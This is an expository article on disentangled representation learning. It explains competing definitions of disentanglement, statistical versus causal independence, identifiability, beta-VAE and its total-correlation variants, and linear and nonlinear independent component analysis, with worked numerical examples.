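# Disentangled representations, statistical independence and causal factorisation

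## What is a disentangled representation?

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is a description of data in which each underlying property that varies between examples has its own separate part. For face photographs, one number might stand for hair length and another for the direction the head is facing. Most of the research concerns neural networks that learn such descriptions from unlabelled data. Researchers who study causality also use "disentangled" for a way of writing a probability distribution as a product of separate cause-and-effect mechanisms. The two groups often mean different things by "independence".

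### Factors, latent variables and codes

A simple example is a computer program that picks a horizontal position, a vertical position, a size and a hue, then draws one square with those properties on a black background. At 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the picture consists of 12,288 numbers, but the four properties determine all of them. These properties are the factors of variation. They are also latent variables, because a model that receives only the pictures never observes them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual assumption as a two-step process in which the latent variables z are sampled from a distribution P(z), and the observation x is then sampled from P(x|z). In the drawing program, the second step involves no chance, since the same four values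 always give the same picture.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) defines a representation as "a latent numerical summary of data that encodes semantically meaningful features". A neural network called the encoder computes this summary, turning the 12,288 pixel values into a short list of numbers, the code. A second network, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. Training the two together to reproduce their input favours codes that keep the information in the picture, but it does not favour codes that store size and hue in separate coordinates. The term "latent variables" can refer either to the true variables that the program used or to the coordinates of the code, which are learned and meant to stand for the true ones, and disentanglement concerns how the two sets match up.

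### One factor, one coordinate

Later work usually traces the aim to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*. They observed that the explanatory factors behind data "tend to change independently of each other in the input distribution", and that only a few change at a time in a sequence of real-world inputs. Their example was an ordinary image, which arises from light sources, object shapes and surface materials. Shadows cast across objects create false edges, so the value of a single pixel rarely depends on just one factor. They also distinguished disentangling from the older goal of invariance. A face recogniser whose features are invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting, whereas a disentangled code keeps that information and represents it separately, because one often cannot know in advance which factors a later task will need.

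Locatello and colleagues condense the intuition into a rule, that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one coordinate of the code. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give a formal version. Write the true factors as z₁, …, zₙ and the code as c₁, …, cₙ. The code matches the factors if, for every j,

cⱼ = hⱼ(zₖ), with k = π(j),

where π is a reordering of the numbers 1 to n and each hⱼ is an invertible function of a single number. The reordering lets the model store size in the third coordinate when the program listed it first. The functions hⱼ let it record size as a logarithm or with the sign flipped. Neither freedom mixes one factor with another.

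Some definitions are stricter. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) allows each coordinate to differ from its factor only by a scale and a shift, which permits a change of units but not a logarithm. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) also defines a learned model as disentangled when its coordinates correspond one-to-one with the latent factors of the true model.

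A code can contain all the information about the factors without being disentangled. Suppose the encoder puts size plus hue in one coordinate and size minus hue in another. Half the sum of the two coordinates gives the size, and half their difference gives the hue. But raising the first coordinate while holding the second fixed makes the square grow and change colour together. Eastwood and colleagues discuss the general case, a code that mixes the factors linearly and evenly. A linear predictor can recover every factor perfectly from such a code, yet the code gets zero, the worst possible value, on their disentanglement score.

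The definition places no condition on how often the factors take particular values. Suppose the drawing program is changed to make large squares mostly red and small ones mostly blue. An encoder that outputs position, size and hue still satisfies the formula. Its size coordinate is now a good predictor of its hue coordinate, but only because size and hue are now related in the squares themselves.

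### Statistical independence and correlation

Variables are statistically independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ).

Learning the value of one then tells nothing about the others. Zero correlation is a weaker condition, which rules out only a straight-line trend between two variables. A small example separates the two:

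- Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x².
- The means of x and of xy = x³ are both zero, so the correlation is zero, although x determines y completely.

If x and y were independent, the pair x = 0, y = 1 would occur with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, but it never occurs.

The distinction between uncorrelated and independent features matters because common methods differ in which they aim for. Principal component analysis, probably the oldest technique for extracting features, yields uncorrelated features. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are fully independent. Bengio and colleagues remarked that the goal of ICA looks similar to disentangling. But the simplest form of ICA assumes a linear transformation, and they doubted that such a transformation could adequately connect truly independent factors to complex real-world data.

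Under the one-factor-one-coordinate definition, a code's coordinates are independent exactly when the factors are. This is because each hⱼ is invertible and acts on a single number, so it can neither create nor remove dependence between variables. Requiring independent coordinates would therefore exclude every correct code for the program that draws large red squares, whose factors are dependent.

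Most models and metrics nevertheless treat both the generating factors and the latent variables as statistically independent, according to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). These include the beta-VAE, an encoder and decoder trained under extra pressure towards a simple, factorised code, and the line of models that followed it. Bengio and colleagues, whose text this tradition draws on, were less committed to independence. They also listed "simplicity of factor dependencies" among the useful assumptions about the world, writing that in a good high-level representation the factors are related through simple, typically linear dependencies. Factors that depend on one another linearly are not independent, so both readings of "disentangled" can be traced to the same text.

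### Three meanings of "independent"

Wang and colleagues illustrate dependent factors with a scene of a lamp, a swinging pendulum and its shadow. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and length. Whether these factors count as independent depends on which definition of independence is used.

If "independent" refers to the factors' values, the lamp, the pendulum and the shadow are not independent, because the positions of the lamp and the pendulum determine the shadow. This kind of independence is statistical, a property of the distribution P(z), and it can fail for things we would want to represent separately. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a fork and a knife tend to appear together, yet we may still want a representation to treat them as separate entities.

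In causal work, "independent" usually describes mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes. Two mechanisms are independent if changing one does not change the other and knowing one gives no information about the other. Moving the lamp changes the shadow, but not the geometry by which the lamp and pendulum produce it. Schölkopf and colleagues stress that many variables in a causal system are statistically dependent even when all its mechanisms are independent in this sense. The product of such mechanisms is the causal factorisation, which they also call the disentangled factorisation.

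Other researchers define disentanglement by the effects that factors have on the observation. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) define factors as properties whose small changes move the observation in perpendicular directions. This definition requires neither statistical independence nor a causal account of how the factors are related. Their example is hair length and gender, which are clearly distinct and often statistically dependent, though a direct causal link between them is hard to specify.

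Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, similarly define a factor by how it acts on the observation, so changing how often particular combinations of factors occur does not change what the factors are. They offer several criteria for separate effects. Under one, no two factors may influence the same pixel. A looser criterion lets the affected pixels overlap, as with shadows and partial occlusion, provided that neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. They concede that none of these criteria is universal in the way that statistical independence is. Readers who come from causal work may misread the title, because "mechanism" here means the map from factors to observation, whereas a causal mechanism may link one factor to another.

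### Competing definitions

Researchers have not settled on a definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, wrote that the field had no generally agreed definition. Locatello and colleagues (2019) and Eastwood and colleagues (2022) repeated the point. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, add that there is no consensus even on whether the latent variables should be mutually independent. *L-VAE* (2025) notes that various definitions exist and adopts one in which independent Gaussian sources generate the data.

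Wang and Yao propose a reconciliation in which simple latent variables, such as an apple's colour and shape, should be independent, while complex ones built from them, such as the concept of an apple, need not be. This probably does not settle much, because the simple properties can also be dependent. In any large set of fruit photographs, colour and shape are correlated because bananas are both yellow and elongated.

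Higgins and colleagues went further than most towards a new formal definition, which they based on symmetry in the physicist's sense, meaning a transformation that changes some aspects of a thing and leaves others alone. Their example is a small grid world with one object that can step horizontally, step vertically or shift in hue. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite one, and the hues form a circle. The transformations form a group G that is the product of three subgroups, G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c, one for each kind of change. Let f be the map from states of the world to codes. The definition first requires that transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching transformation to the code: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w and every transformation g. It also requires that the code divide into subspaces so that each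 subgroup changes only its own subspace.

This departs usefully from the one-coordinate rule, because a subspace may have several dimensions. A position that wraps around is a point on a circle, and Higgins and colleagues give a code for the grid world that stores each property as a point on its own circle, using two real numbers for each. When they trained an existing disentangling model on pictures of the grid world, it nearly separated the three properties onto three axes but did not preserve the wrap-around.

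The definition also excludes some separations that seem natural. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing the turns in the opposite order, so the group of three-dimensional rotations does not split into a product of rotations about three axes. Under this definition, all rotation belongs in one subspace, and no algorithm could separate it further.

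The definition does not specify which split of the group to use. Some splits may mix position with colour, and Higgins and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a natural decomposition. They suggest that an agent could discover one by acting on the world, and the follow-up work *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) treats such interaction as necessary. Wang and colleagues describe the symmetry definition, like the intuitive one, as assuming that the factors are naturally independent. This is true only in a loose sense, because the definition contains no probability distribution. It requires that each kind of change be possible whatever the state of the other properties, and a grid world in which the object is usually red on the left and blue on the right would meet that condition.

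### Identifiability

A definition specifies when a code is right, but a learner trained only on images has no true factors to compare its code with. Identifiability would make up for this. A model is identifiable if the data distribution and the stated assumptions together determine the latent variables up to harmless changes, usually reordering and rescaling each coordinate. Any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data perfectly must then have the same factors, up to these changes. Without identifiability, two training runs can fit the data equally well but produce incompatible codes.

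Moran and Aragam show how it fails in one of the simplest models in statistics, linear factor analysis. The observation is x = Bz + ε, where B is a matrix, ε is noise and the latent variables z are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. For any rotation matrix P, we can define new latent variables z′ = Pᵀz and a new matrix B′ = BP. Then B′z′ = BPPᵀz = Bz, so the observations are the same. The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians, because rotation does not change their distribution. Infinitely many sets of factors therefore explain the data equally well, and collecting more data does not help. The remedy is to add an assumption about B or the distribution of z that rotation would violate. Moran and Aragam also distinguish identifying the latent variables from identifying the causal relations among them, since success at either does not guarantee the other.

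The choice of assumption can determine which factors count as "true". Simon and colleagues ask how a model should represent the position of a ball on a field. It could use two Cartesian coordinates, or a distance and an angle from a central point, and each pair can be computed from the other. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are statistically independent, but the distance and angle are not, because the ball can be further away in the direction of a corner. Assuming independence would then favour the Cartesian coordinates. If the field is circular instead, the same assumption would favour the distance and angle from its centre, because they are independent and the Cartesian coordinates are not.

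## How do beta-VAEs push latent variables towards statistical independence?

The goal of encoding data in statistically independent variables is decades older than the beta-VAE. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that sensory systems recode their input to remove redundancy, so that different cells do not repeat the same information. In 1989, Barlow and two co-workers proposed a way to find factorial codes for binary data. A factorial code loses no information, and its parts are statistically independent.

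### Factorial codes

Suppose four symbols A, B, C and D occur with probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The code A = 00, B = 01, C = 10, D = 11 is factorial, meaning that its bits are statistically independent. Each bit is 0 with probability 3/4, and both are 0 with probability 9/16, which is 3/4 × 3/4. The code A = 00, D = 01, B = 10, C = 11 also gives each symbol its own label, but its bits are dependent.

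Barlow's criterion was to choose the lossless code with the smallest sum of the entropies of its single bits. The entropy of a bit measures how uncertain its value is. Here the sum is 1.62 bits for the factorial code and 1.77 bits for the other. Since both codes contain the same information about the symbols, the extra 0.14 bits (calculated before rounding) are redundancy between the two positions.

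In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning factorial codes by training neural networks against each other. A detector produces each part of the code, and a predictor estimates that detector's output from the outputs of the other detectors alone. Training improves the predictor's accuracy while pushing the detector to make its output as unpredictable as possible. If training reaches its best outcome, no part of the code helps to predict another. Early unsupervised methods like this one did not scale well to complex images.

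### The variational autoencoder

The beta-VAE modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced as a method for learning models with continuous latent variables from large datasets. An ordinary autoencoder gives each picture one fixed code, whereas a VAE gives it a small cloud of possible codes. A picture x passes through the model in three steps:

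1. The encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate j. These define a Gaussian distribution of codes for that picture, q(z|x).
2. The model draws a code from this distribution by setting zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where each εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian.
3. The decoder turns z into a distribution over pictures, p(x|z).

The model also has a prior, p(z), which is a fixed distribution that the codes should resemble. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate, and with all coordinates independent. Training maximises, on average over the pictures,

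E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). This quantity is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the picture, and its usual name is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The first part is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture from its code. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that, for a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed variance τ², this term equals the average squared error multiplied by −1/(2τ²), plus a constant. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q − log p over draws from q, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

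With Gaussian codes, each coordinate contributes

½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

to the KL term. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture costs nothing, but it is pure noise and contains no information. If the encoder instead gives some picture a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that coordinate costs about 3.8 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Precise codes therefore cost more than vague ones, and the encoder can lower the total by leaving out details that do little for reconstruction.

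The encoder adds separate noise to each coordinate, so the coordinates are independent for any single picture, but they can still be dependent across the dataset. For example, if the encoder gives large squares high means in two coordinates and small squares low means in both, one coordinate predicts the other. Only the KL term discourages this dependence, because it pulls each picture's distribution towards a prior whose coordinates are independent.

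### The beta-VAE objective

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, strengthened that pull by multiplying the KL term by a number β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, the objective is the same as the ordinary VAE's. Higgins et al. derived it by treating training as a constrained problem, in which the model reconstructs its input as well as possible while the KL term stays below a limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They hypothesised that if at least some of the true factors are independent, a tightly constrained code would be most efficient when it represented those factors separately.

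The derivation divided the true factors into a conditionally independent group and a conditionally dependent group. Only the independent factors had to be disentangled, and the dependent ones could stay mixed together in other coordinates. The original method was therefore not guaranteed to separate every factor a person might name.

Raising β makes reconstructions blurrier, and the code may drop factors that change only a few pixels. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) pointed out in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* that at very high values the penalty drives every mean towards 0 and every variance towards 1, so the code hardly depends on the picture. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rose and then fell as β increased. The factors stayed mixed when β was too low, and when it was too high there were fewer usable coordinates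 than factors, so factors had to share them. The best β also grew with the number of coordinates. In their experiments β ranged from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset.

### First results on dSprites and faces

To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues built a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, later known as dSprites or 2D Shapes. It contains one 64 by 64 pixel picture for each combination of 3 shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations, or 737,280 pictures in total. Because each combination appears exactly once, the factors are statistically independent.

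Their score uses pairs of pictures that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. They encoded both pictures, took the absolute difference between the codes, and averaged it over many pairs. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the shared factor from this average. If one coordinate encodes only size, for example, its average difference is close to zero when size is the shared factor. The accuracies on 5,000 test samples were as follows.

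| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN (trained with some supervision) | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Independent component analysis | 42.03% |

The results for the two linear methods suggest that the score does not measure independence. Principal component analysis scored twice as high as independent component analysis, although only the latter aims for full independence. Higgins and colleagues wrote that independent latent variables are not necessarily disentangled, because they may not correspond to the factors that generated the data.

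The large gap between the beta-VAE and the VAE did not appear in another laboratory's setup. When Kumar and colleagues computed the same kind of score on the same dataset with a different linear classifier, the VAE scored 81.3 and the beta-VAE with β = 4 scored 80.7. They needed β = 60 to reach 95.7, and the reconstruction error was then more than six times that of the VAE. The score is also unreliable, because a model that completely ignores one factor can still get a perfect score.

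Higgins and colleagues judged the results for pictures of faces and chairs by eye. They varied one coordinate while holding the others fixed and looked at how the decoder's output changed. On CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, the beta-VAE with β = 250 had separate coordinates for head direction, emotion and hair style, while the ordinary VAE mixed head direction with emotion and gender. The difference was smaller on a dataset of computer-generated 3D faces. Both models separated lighting from the vertical angle of the head, but the VAE had trouble turning the head smoothly from side to side.

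Changing one of the CelebA coordinates turned an elderly man into a younger woman. Higgins and colleagues listed this among the factors their model had learned, but most people would describe it as two properties, age and gender.

### Splitting the KL term

Higgins and colleagues did not say exactly which part of the KL term encourages independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered this by dividing its average over the dataset into three parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all N pictures together:

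q(z) = (1/N) × [q(z|x₁) + … + q(z|x_N)].

Write q(zⱼ) for the distribution of coordinate j alone, and Πⱼ for a product over all coordinates. For a picture x and one of its codes z, the KL term averages log[q(z|x)/p(z)]. We can insert q(z) and Πⱼ q(zⱼ) into this ratio, each once above and once below the line, without changing its value:

log[q(z|x)/p(z)] = log[q(z|x)/q(z)] + log[q(z)/Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log[Πⱼ q(zⱼ)/Πⱼ p(zⱼ)].

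The final denominator uses the fact that the prior is a product, p(z) = Πⱼ p(zⱼ). Averaging both sides over pictures and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

- I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and code, or how much the code tells about which picture it came from.
- KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) is the total correlation. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent across the dataset.
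- The remaining sum compares each coordinate separately with its standard Gaussian prior, so it takes no account of how the coordinates are related.

Total correlation has a simple formula for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, namely −½ ln(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.8 this gives

−½ ln(1 − 0.64) = −½ ln 0.36 ≈ 0.51 nats.

Jeong and Song (2019) note in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* that the total correlation of two variables equals their mutual information. So in this case, knowing one coordinate gives 0.51 nats of information about the other. This information is zero when the correlation is zero and about 1.96 nats when the correlation is 0.99. Total correlation also detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses.

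A beta-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by β. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) argue that this explains its blurry reconstructions. Pressure on total correlation favours independent coordinates, but the same β also reduces the mutual information between the input and the code, and a decoder cannot restore details that the code does not contain. Kim and Mnih doubted that the extra pressure on mutual information was necessary or desirable.

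Part of their reason was the weak performance of InfoGAN, which builds on the generative adversarial network instead of the VAE. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces pictures from random numbers while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside a few of the random inputs as a code and trains the generator to make this code easy to recover from the picture, which increases the mutual information between the two. It can separate some factors, but its training was less stable than a VAE's, and its results on dSprites were poor. Kim and Mnih tried a more stable version with four continuous coordinates and one three-way category for shape. Even in the best run, the model learned only the size factor and put information about position into the category meant for shape.

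### Raising the limit during training

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, kept the KL term whole and changed its target during training. Their objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where C is the desired size of the KL term and γ = 1,000 keeps the actual value close to it. For dSprites they raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. At first the model has almost no capacity and can store only what helps reconstruction most. Further factors enter the code as C rises, and the larger final capacity permits sharp pictures.

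One test of the order in which factors enter used a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors and learned how precisely to transmit each one. With a capacity below 5 nats, it transmitted only the horizontal and vertical positions, with equal information about each. Size began to enter at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8 nats. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong.

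The KL term is only an upper bound on the information in the code, as Burgess and colleagues acknowledge. Identifying one of 737,280 equally likely pictures takes ln 737,280 ≈ 13.5 nats. The split therefore shows that at C = 25, at least 11.5 nats must consist of total correlation and mismatch between individual coordinates and the prior. A high limit allows dependence between coordinates, and nothing in this objective specifically reduces it.

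On a coloured version of dSprites, the full model used separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position, size, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. It left the other two of its ten coordinates unused. On pictures of chairs, individual coordinates controlled the viewing angle, the size, or the style of the legs and back. Burgess and colleagues supported these results with pictures rather than scores.

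### Penalising total correlation directly

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The difficulty is computing it, because q(z) is a mixture of as many Gaussians as there are pictures. They avoided the computation by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell two kinds of code apart:

- Real codes come from encoding a batch of randomly chosen pictures.
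- Shuffled codes come from taking such a batch and permuting each coordinate separately, so that the first coordinate may belong to one picture and the second to another. Each coordinate keeps its own distribution, but the links between coordinates disappear.

If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that a code z is real rather than shuffled, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes estimates the total correlation. When the coordinates are independent, real and shuffled codes have the same distribution, so a perfect discriminator outputs one half for every code. The encoder learns to make the two distributions match, much as Schmidhuber's detectors learned to produce outputs that their predictors couldn't predict. In practice the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ.

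Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the beta-VAE using a new disentanglement score of their own, where 1 is perfect. On dSprites, with ten random starts per setting, FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82 (γ = 40), while the beta-VAE reached about 0.73 (β = 4) at a similar reconstruction error. Both models captured position and size but did poorly on rotation and shape. On a more complex dataset of coloured 3D objects, their best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

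The beta-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has an equivalent objective. It gives total correlation the weight β and leaves the other two parts of the KL term at weight 1, so its β corresponds to 1 + γ in FactorVAE. It needs no discriminator, because it estimates q(z) from the training batch. A plain average over a random batch would usually give a value near zero, since the code z is likely only under the picture that produced it, and that picture is usually not in the batch. Chen and colleagues therefore always include the picture that produced z and reduce the weights to compensate. For a batch of M pictures, the estimate of log q(z) is

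log{(1/(NM)) × [q(z|x₁) + … + q(z|x_M)]}.

This estimate is biased, but it requires no additional network and no extra settings to tune.

They compared the methods on dSprites and on 3D faces, whose known factors were lighting and two angles of the head. The beta-TCVAE generally had the highest median score, though about half its runs could still do poorly. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. They concluded that penalising total correlation was responsible for the beta-VAE's success. They also averaged results over 40 random starts for each value of β, and found that lower total correlation went with higher disentanglement scores in the beta-TCVAE, and less strongly in the beta-VAE. This evidence only partly supports their explanation, because changing β can affect more than total correlation, and the factors in both datasets were already independent.

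### Penalising covariance

Kumar and colleagues designed DIP-VAE to make q(z) as a whole match the prior. Minimising the KL divergence between them would penalise total correlation and each coordinate's separate mismatch with the prior, but not mutual information. Because this divergence is hard to compute, they matched covariances instead. The prior's covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so DIP-VAE adds a penalty for squared deviations from those values.

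The covariance of the codes comes from the noise that the encoder adds and from the variation of the means μ(x) across pictures. The noise is independent for each coordinate, so all covariance between different coordinates comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty only to the means and keeps every coordinate active, which can spread one factor over several coordinates if the code has more coordinates than the data has factors. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the complete codes, so a surplus coordinate can consist of noise.

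Zero covariance does not guarantee independence, as the earlier example of x and x² showed. For DIP-VAE-II on dSprites, Kumar and colleagues also penalised third-order moments, which measure features such as skew that covariance does not. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), part of a later large comparison of these methods, describes DIP-VAE as related to the total correlation penalty.

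On dSprites, whether DIP-VAE-I or the beta-VAE did better depended on the score. On the score that Higgins and colleagues had introduced, DIP-VAE-I got 98.7 and the beta-VAE with β = 60 got 95.7. DIP-VAE-I also had almost the same reconstruction error as a VAE. But the beta-VAE's coordinates looked better separated when Kumar and colleagues varied them one at a time. On a new score that they designed to agree better with such inspection, the beta-VAE got 0.55 and DIP-VAE-I got 0.19. DIP-VAE-II got 0.53, with about 30% less reconstruction error than the beta-VAE. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-I and a beta-VAE with β = 32 had nearly equal new scores, 3.69 and 3.72, but their reconstruction errors were 0.090 and 0.157.

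### Is low total correlation enough?

Kim and Mnih cautioned that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. An encoder that ignores the image and always returns the prior has zero total correlation, but its code is useless. Total correlation is also zero if every coordinate but one is noise, since the informative coordinate has nothing to depend on. Kim and Mnih therefore compared models at similar reconstruction errors. Jeong and Song also argued that penalising total correlation is not sufficient, pointing to factors that take only a few values, such as shape. Their model represented such factors with a separate discrete variable and scored roughly 10 points higher than FactorVAE on dSprites, on a 100-point scale.

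Latent variables need to be statistically independent for disentanglement only if the underlying factors are independent. When the factors are dependent, a correct code has dependent coordinates too. For example, if size and hue are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, every code that gives each its own coordinate has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, and a code with a lower value would be wrong. Later researchers, including Simon and colleagues, therefore dropped the independence requirement.

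The developers of these methods knew of the problem. Kim and Mnih wrote that their definition leaves out correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets. Kumar and colleagues noted that beards are rare among the women in CelebA, and thought that such natural dependence between attributes made the task of disentanglement less well defined.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 3D faces that varied only in the two angles of the head. They sampled the angles under four schemes, two of which made the angles dependent on each other. The beta-TCVAE could separate the angles under all four schemes, and did so more often than the beta-VAE, but uneven sampling made success less likely overall. The dependence was mild, since every combination of angles occurred and the most common was only four times as likely as the rarest.

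## Can statistical independence alone identify the true factors?

Suppose the true factors are independent, as they are in dSprites, and an encoder produces a code with independent coordinates and no loss of information. Those coordinates may still be mixtures of the factors. Independence nearly always rules out such mixtures if the factors combine linearly to produce the observation, but it does not rule them out if the factors can combine in any smooth, invertible way.

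### Linear independent component analysis

When two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. Linear ICA aims to recover the voices without knowing the weights. The recordings are modelled as x = As, where s contains the independent sources (here, the voices) and A is the unknown matrix of weights. Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. Linear ICA cannot determine the order or scale of the sources. For example, doubling a source and halving its weights gives the same recordings.

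Principal component analysis does the first part of the work. Once the components are uncorrelated and have variance one, only a rotation (perhaps with a reflection) remains unknown. Independence can often settle the rotation. For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, with coordinates

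a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are uncorrelated but dependent. When a takes its largest value, √2, both sources must equal 1, so b must be 0.

Comon proved that independence determines the sources, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this condition to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source is allowed because any rotation that mixes it must also mix in a non-Gaussian one.

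Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows how non-Gaussianity can guide the search. Excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers, is 0 for a Gaussian variable, −1.2 for a uniform one and 3 for a Laplace one, whose density has a sharp central peak. If independent sources have variance one and the squared weights wⱼ² add up to 1, the weighted sum has excess kurtosis

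w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + wₙ⁴ kurt(sₙ).

An equal mixture of two Laplace sources has weights 1/√2, so its excess kurtosis is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, half that of either source. The direction with the most extreme kurtosis is therefore a source. This method fails when every source has zero excess kurtosis, but Comon's theorem can still apply because such sources need not be Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals −a, 0 or a with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian.

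With two Gaussian sources, independence gives no information about the rotation, which is why linear factor analysis is not identifiable. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and define a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then

a² + b² = ½(z₁ + z₂)² + ½(z₁ − z₂)² = z₁² + z₂².

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) exp[−(z₁² + z₂²)/2], which depends only on z₁² + z₂². The change of coordinates preserves both this sum and area, so a and b have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂. They are also independent standard Gaussians, as are the coordinates produced by any other rotation. Rotating a VAE's latent variables therefore does not change how well they fit its usual prior.

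### The Darmois construction

In nonlinear ICA, the observation is x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that this problem always has infinitely many solutions unless f is restricted. A method Georges Darmois described in the early 1950s can produce these solutions by transforming any continuous variables into independent ones.

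Let x₁ be a child's age and x₂ the child's height, which are strongly dependent.

1. Replace age by its rank. Let y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of children who are no older than this one. It is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace height by its rank among children of the same age. Let y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). At every age a tenth of the children belong to the shortest tenth, and so on, so y₂ is uniform whatever the age.
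3. With more variables, continue in the same way, ranking each one among cases that agree on all the earlier ones.

Because y₂ has the same distribution at every age, it is independent of y₁. The code also loses no information, since y₁ gives the age, and the age and y₂ together give the height. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes Hyvärinen and Pajunen's version as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a procedure that makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

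Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, 2021) point out that the order of the variables is arbitrary and that a different order gives a different solution. Starting with height gives the child's height rank, then their age rank among children of the same height. These two numbers are also independent and preserve all the information, but neither depends on age alone. Reordering and rescaling therefore cannot turn one code into the other, and independence gives no reason to prefer either.

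Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that one can also transform the variables before applying the construction. Almost any function of age and height can then be the first component, because the construction will supply a second component that is independent of it. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps, because applying a function to each component separately can give it any continuous distribution.

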